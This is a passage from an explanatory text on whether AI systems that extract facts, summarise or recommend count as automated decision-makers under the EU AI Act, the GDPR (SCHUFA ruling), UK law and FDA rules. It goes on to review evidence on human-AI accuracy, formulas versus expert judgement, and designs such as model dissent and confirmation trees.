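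In one example, an AI system calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay their visas. A rule engine, which is ordinary software, then applies these rates to named travellers and flags some of them for further checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, because the first produces only statistics and the second is not an AI system. The combination is high-risk because it assesses the risk that a particular person poses.

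The same reasoning probably applies when Lind's town sends five extracted fields to a rule engine. The fields determine whether she gets the benefit, so the extraction can't be separated from the decision. The system wouldn't be exempt from classification just because the model doesn't choose the outcome. If the town gave the same fields to a caseworker who had to review the documents, there would be a stronger case for exempting the extraction.

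A rule engine brings heavier duties than a hurried caseworker with a summary, although its decisions are easier to trace. This could push offices towards relying on the caseworker, which would be unfortunate. But the Commission's approach has a good reason behind it, because nobody may notice a misread household size before the engine refuses the claim. Tests and oversight should therefore cover the whole system, including the step that reads the file.

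The draft describes a system for courts that extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases. That task alone could qualify as preparation, but if the system also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment, the whole system is high-risk. Grouping 3,000 letters about a planned road, by contrast, doesn't seem to be listed in Annex III, because the model isn't helping to decide anyone's individual case. The Commission treats that list as exhaustive, so even a grouping that hides a whole point of view could fall outside these duties without needing an exception.

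### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards. On 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that an earlier step can itself be the automated decision, so Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

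SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

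The court said Article 22 applies under three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, so the term can include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It concluded that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

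The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency that had calculated the score. The applicant might then be unable to get an explanation from either, because the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

### From a score to a summary or a group

Sorting people into groups can work much like giving them credit scores. Suppose a model in Lind's town labels claimants "low risk" or "high risk", and caseworkers refuse nearly everyone labelled "high risk". The label then has the same practical role as the low score, even though a caseworker signs each refusal. Sorting claims by the street they come from to send each one to the right team has no comparable effect on the outcome.

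A summary usually leaves the reader more to decide than a score does. But if the summary says "she lives alone" and the caseworker refuses Lind's claim on that basis without checking the letter, the caseworker has drawn strongly on the summary. The ruling doesn't settle whether a court would call the summary itself a decision. It concerned a probability that one company calculated and another used, and the court referred to the involvement of three parties when it explained the gap in legal protection. In Lind's case, the town both produces the summary and makes the decision, so Lind can direct her questions to one organisation. A court could also reach the same result more simply, by finding that the caseworker's signature was a formality and that the refusal was automated.

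The table below applies both EU tests to Lind's claim. No court has ruled on these arrangements, so the answers are inferences from the draft guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling.

| Arrangement | High-risk under the AI Act? | Automated decision under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker gets the fields and reviews the file | Probably not | Probably not |
| Caseworker gets a summary and doesn't open the file | Uncertain | Possibly |
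| Caseworker gets a recommendation | Yes | Yes, if she draws strongly on it |
| Rule engine gets the fields | Probably | Yes |
| Model decides | Yes | Yes |

### The British and American tests

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its own version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in making it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act permits more automated decisions than the EU's rules, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must still be able to get information about it, give their views, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

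A system that recommends a decision can therefore stay outside the British rules for automated decisions if the caseworker really considers the claim, but it would be high-risk under the Commission's reading of the AI Act however carefully she considers it.

American law makes a similar distinction for medical software. Since 2016, some programs that support clinical decisions have not counted as medical devices, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate them as devices. To qualify for this exemption, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

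In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies these criteria. Software for decisions that a clinician must make at once generally doesn't meet them, because the FDA doesn't expect her to be able to review the basis for a recommendation properly. The revised guidance is more lenient on software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

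All these tests depend on how much the software influences the decision, and a person's signature alone satisfies none of them. They differ most over recommendations. Under the Commission's draft, software that makes a specific recommendation does not qualify for the exception for preparation. In the United States, a recommendation is acceptable if the clinician can examine its basis. The British test depends on what the person contributes to the decision.

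The tests also depend on different evidence. A provider under the AI Act and a software company under the American rules must consider what their product is intended to do, which they can do before anyone uses it. The relevant evidence under the SCHUFA ruling and the British test is how people make decisions in practice. A town could design its system carefully, with a quotation beside every field, and still end up making automated decisions because its caseworkers stopped reading the quotations.

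The town can't tell whether this has happened by counting how often caseworkers agree with the model. Suppose the model misreads household size in 20 of 1,000 files. A caseworker who catches every mistake agrees with the model in 980 files, while one who never checks agrees in all 1,000. Both agree "in almost all cases", but only the first is making her own decision. The town could tell them apart by planting errors in closed cases, as it could to test summaries.

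## What is lost when the model does not make the final judgement?

An office that doesn't let a model make the final judgement may lose accuracy, because the model might have got some cases right that a person or a rule gets wrong. It also loses the chance that the model would take into account a fact nobody thought to ask for. How much is lost depends on who or what decides instead.

### People with AI and AI alone

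*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Few of the systems were language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. But people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

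This average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns in an experiment that kept the screen layout and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
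| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the results in the table, but it remains a hypothesis.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, usually a suggested answer. The losses therefore apply mostly to recommendation designs. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks fixed in advance, which is closer to a split design. On average, these combinations did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so we can't tell whether dividing the work helped.

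The experiments may also have understated how well people would do at work. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. Most participants had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. When the AI explained its answers but nobody gave feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though its interval included zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else could explain the difference. Lind's caseworker also works without feedback unless her office tells her which of her decisions reviewers later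 found to be wrong.

### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with a language model. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

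The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could be due to chance (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Its estimated lead over the physicians who worked without it was 16 points. The interval for that lead is wide (2 to 30) because the model went through the six cases only three times.

Why the physicians gained so little is unknown. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), proposed explanations include poor prompts, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of them.

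Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case before the model saw them. People prepared the case and the model judged it, which is the reverse of a split design. The trial shows that GPT-4 could judge a well-prepared case, but not that it could have got the facts from a patient.

Models don't always outscore physicians. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) cites a review of 83 studies in which generative models, mostly older ones, averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy and had no overall advantage over physicians. Expert physicians did 15.8 per cent better than the models.

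### Has the gap changed since?

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases with 70 other physicians and changed how the physicians worked with the model. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85 per cent when they consulted the model first. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the model's comments. The model alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group's score with the model.

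The gap between physicians using the model and the model alone fell from 16 points to between 2 and 8. Both trials used GPT-4, so how the physicians worked with it probably explains much of the change, although the later trial used a newer version and different physicians.

In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to manage a patient's care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports that students with a model diagnosed more accurately than either the students or the model alone.

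These trials used written cases, and the benefit in real care may be smaller. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities saw 9,691 patients, some with help from a language model and some without. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients seen with the model's help and 2.0 per cent of those seen without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial didn't test the model alone, so it can't show how the officers' final say affected outcomes.

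The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all different from those in the 2024 analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That loss is larger than the −0.23 found in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

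The new analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031), which the 2024 analysis had not found. This is mildly encouraging for designs that split the work, but the new analysis presents the finding as exploratory, the experiments differed in many other ways, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

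The gap shrank in one setting, reversed in another and persisted on average. The GPT-4 trials used models far weaker than today's, and *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually lag behind the newest models. If the 2024 pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will reduce accuracy more on tasks where models' lead over people grows. A split design could reduce accuracy more than a recommendation design on those tasks, because the person never receives the model's answer.

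### Facts that don't fit a field

Leaving the final judgement to a rule engine loses different things from leaving it to a person. Suppose a woman in Lind's town applies for housing benefit a week after her husband's death. The tenancy agreement is still in his name, and the landlord will change it next month. The model extracts all five facts correctly, but the engine refuses the claim because the tenancy is not in her name. Her letter explains this, but the scheme has no field for a tenancy in transition. The people who wrote the scheme probably never thought of such a case, and most of them would want her to have the benefit.

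In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of a rare fact that a formula would miss. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury settles the question. Broken legs are so rare that nobody would have included them in the formula.

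The town could add a rule for recent deaths, but it can't list in advance every unusual case, such as a tenancy in an employer's name or a flat that burned down yesterday.

Some standards are hard to turn into code even when everyone can foresee the cases. If the scheme required "reasonable efforts to find cheaper housing", a programmer might turn that into five applications in three months. A wheelchair user who found only two flats with a lift would fail, while someone who sent five hopeless applications would pass. The fixed number makes decisions predictable, but it no longer tests whether the person's efforts were reasonable.

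The programmer could also keep a field called "reasonable efforts" and have the model enter yes or no. The engine would then copy the model's answer into the outcome, so the model would still be deciding whether the efforts were reasonable. If a caseworker filled in that field instead and left the other conditions to the engine, the standard would be preserved, but she would have to spend some time on every file.

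A model confined to one narrow step sees only part of the case, so it can't notice conflicts between the parts or object to the overall purpose.

### Formulas against expert judgement

Research on prediction gives a strong reason to be cautious about always letting people overrule a formula, even though the broken leg seems to justify doing so. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared formulas with experts on questions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient will recover. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal.

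The experts did worse relative to formulas when they also had material from an interview, even though an interview is where one would expect to hear about an unusual fact that a formula would miss, such as a broken leg.

Experts who can see the formula's answer and depart from it often do worse than the formula too. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which clinicians used intelligence tests to recognise progressive brain dysfunction. A formula was right 83 per cent of the time, and experienced clinicians 58 per cent. When the clinicians also saw the formula's result, they reached 75 per cent, so it helped them, but they would have done better by always following it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) reports that, in real workplaces, managers who more often hired against the recommendation of a job test ended up with workers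 who left sooner.

People sometimes know a decisive fact that a formula leaves out, but their overrides can still lower accuracy overall. In a yes-or-no decision, an override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an expert overrides it in 60. In 20 of those she has found a true broken leg, a fact the formula doesn't consider and that makes it wrong. The other 40 only look unusual to her, and the formula is wrong in 4 of them, its normal rate. She corrects 24 errors and creates 36, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.8 per cent. Her overrides do harm overall, even though she can remember 20 cases in which her judgement was plainly better.

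### What this implies for a language model

These results don't show that a rule engine would decide Lind's claim better than a model. The formulas in the old studies predicted events, usually with weights that researchers had fitted to past outcomes. Lind's income limit defines the right answer rather than predicting an event, so the only question is whether the rule engine or the model applies it correctly.

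The comparison is closer when the task is prediction, as in triage or lending. A language model that weighs the facts in these tasks resembles the expert in that nobody has checked its implicit weights against what happened to local patients or borrowers. But it may be more consistent than the expert. Formulas do better partly because they give the same fact the same weight every time, and models can be more consistent than people, although wording still changed some of the models' decisions in Priest's experiments. We can't determine from the old research whether greater consistency would make up for the unchecked weights.

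Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, supports one way of dividing the work. He argued that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts and bad at combining them. An office with thousands of past outcomes could have a model code the facts instead of people, and combine them using a formula fitted to those outcomes. There is much less reason to use a formula with untested weights. In training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge model that weighed a whole rubric generally did better than such a formula.

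A model that reads the whole file could notice the widow's explanation, which a rules engine with five fields can't. In Vera Zúñiga's test with messy notes, a strong end-to-end agent that had the whole file slightly outperformed code that relied on a small model to read the notes. But the test used fixed inputs and included no cases where a rare fact should override the rule. A model might spot such a fact, or it might, like the clinicians, find exceptions where there are none. To find out, an office would have to let the model propose overrides on closed cases and count how many were right.

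### Letting the model dissent

One possible fix is to have the model comment after the rules engine has decided. For example, if the engine refuses a widow's claim, a model then reads the whole file and the outcome, and notes that the tenant died last week and that the scheme doesn't provide for this. The note doesn't change the decision by itself, but a caseworker reads it before the letter goes out.

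The closest test comes from a group of physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered before consulting the model and could then revise their answers after reading its comments. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in only 12, and most of the others did not change. The physicians who saw the model's view first still scored 8.9 per cent better on those two parts, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to defend.

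The researchers didn't plant wrong comments, so neither arrangement tested resistance to bad advice. The trial also covered only decisions by people. A rules engine isn't biased toward its first answer, but it can't reconsider that answer, so a person has to read any dissent.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's analysis seemed to drift towards the physician's answer, which was in the same prompt, even though they had told the model to analyse each case independently first. The model's dissent is worth little if it starts from the decision it is supposed to question. An office can avoid this by having the model assess the file in a separate call that doesn't contain the outcome, then using software to compare the assessment with the outcome.

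The model's dissents are also less useful when more of them are false. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the model objects to 80 of those and to 5 per cent of the right ones, staff receive 575 dissents, of which only one in seven is justified. A busy office may soon stop reading them. If the model objects to just 1 per cent of the right decisions, staff receive 179 dissents, and nearly half are justified.

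Handschuh and colleagues use dissent when an office changes its rules, and they tested this in a pilot with planted contradictions. The system accepts an objection only if it names a decision that the change affects and quotes the stated reason for the change word for word. Nobody can approve the change until a reviewer has dealt with every accepted objection. The quotation check removed none of the model's 34 remarks in the pilot, so it is unclear whether the check works. Applying the same procedure to individual decisions would make dissents harder to ignore, but it would also delay every case with a dissent.

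In the European Union, a model's dissent about a particular claimant might also create a legal problem. Such a dissent is an evaluation of the case, so under the Commission's draft interpretation the office could hardly describe the model's role as preparation.

### Sending on only the disputed cases

An office could instead use the model only where the rules reach no answer. Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate this with three applications to a master's programme. The rules decide two and leave open the third, whose file lists an English test score of 7.0. Only that file goes to the model, which rates admission as likely, unlikely or unclear and gives a reason. An admissions officer then reads the model's note and makes the decision. If the same question keeps coming up, the office can write a rule for it.

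This keeps the number of model calls low, but Handschuh and colleagues have run it only as a demonstration and have not reported its accuracy. It also refers only cases with missing or ambiguous facts. The widow's five fields are all complete and the engine returns a definite refusal, so her file never goes to the model. A case where the rules give a definite but wrong answer needs a dissent or a second decision.

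A second decision on every case is the basis of Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI system decide independently. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Let *h* be the probability that each person is right and *m* the probability that the AI is right, with independent mistakes. The result is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second person is right:

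*hm* + *h*[*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*m*] = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

If each person is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three would be right in 89.6 per cent of cases.

| AI alone | Confirmation tree | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% | 38% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 26% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 23% |

The tree is more accurate than the AI alone when the AI's accuracy, *m*, is below *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), which is 94.1 per cent here. Above that point, giving people the final say lowers accuracy, but only by 0.6 points when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time.

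The same formula applies when the model only settles disputes between people, because the tree is a majority vote of two people and an AI, and the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. If two caseworkers decide first and the model breaks their ties, accuracy is the same, but the office pays for two human decisions per file instead of 1.2 to 1.4. Saving the model for disputed cases makes sense only if the office would have had two people read each file anyway, or wants the model to determine as few outcomes as possible.

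Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine decisions, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and cut the cost of deciding by 28 to 44 per cent. Because the decisions had already been made, the study doesn't show how people behave when they know that a machine will check them or that they are breaking a tie.

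The gain shrinks when the person and the machine make the same mistakes. If their decisions are nearly identical, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a human majority at any level of accuracy. People's decisions usually resemble other people's more than a machine's, which favours combining people with a machine, but a split design can remove that advantage. If a model enters "1" for Lind's household, and a caseworker who sees only the fields refuses the claim, a second call to the same model may misread the letter in the same way and also refuse it. A disagreement can expose the error only if one of the two decisions comes from a person or a different model that has read the letter afresh.
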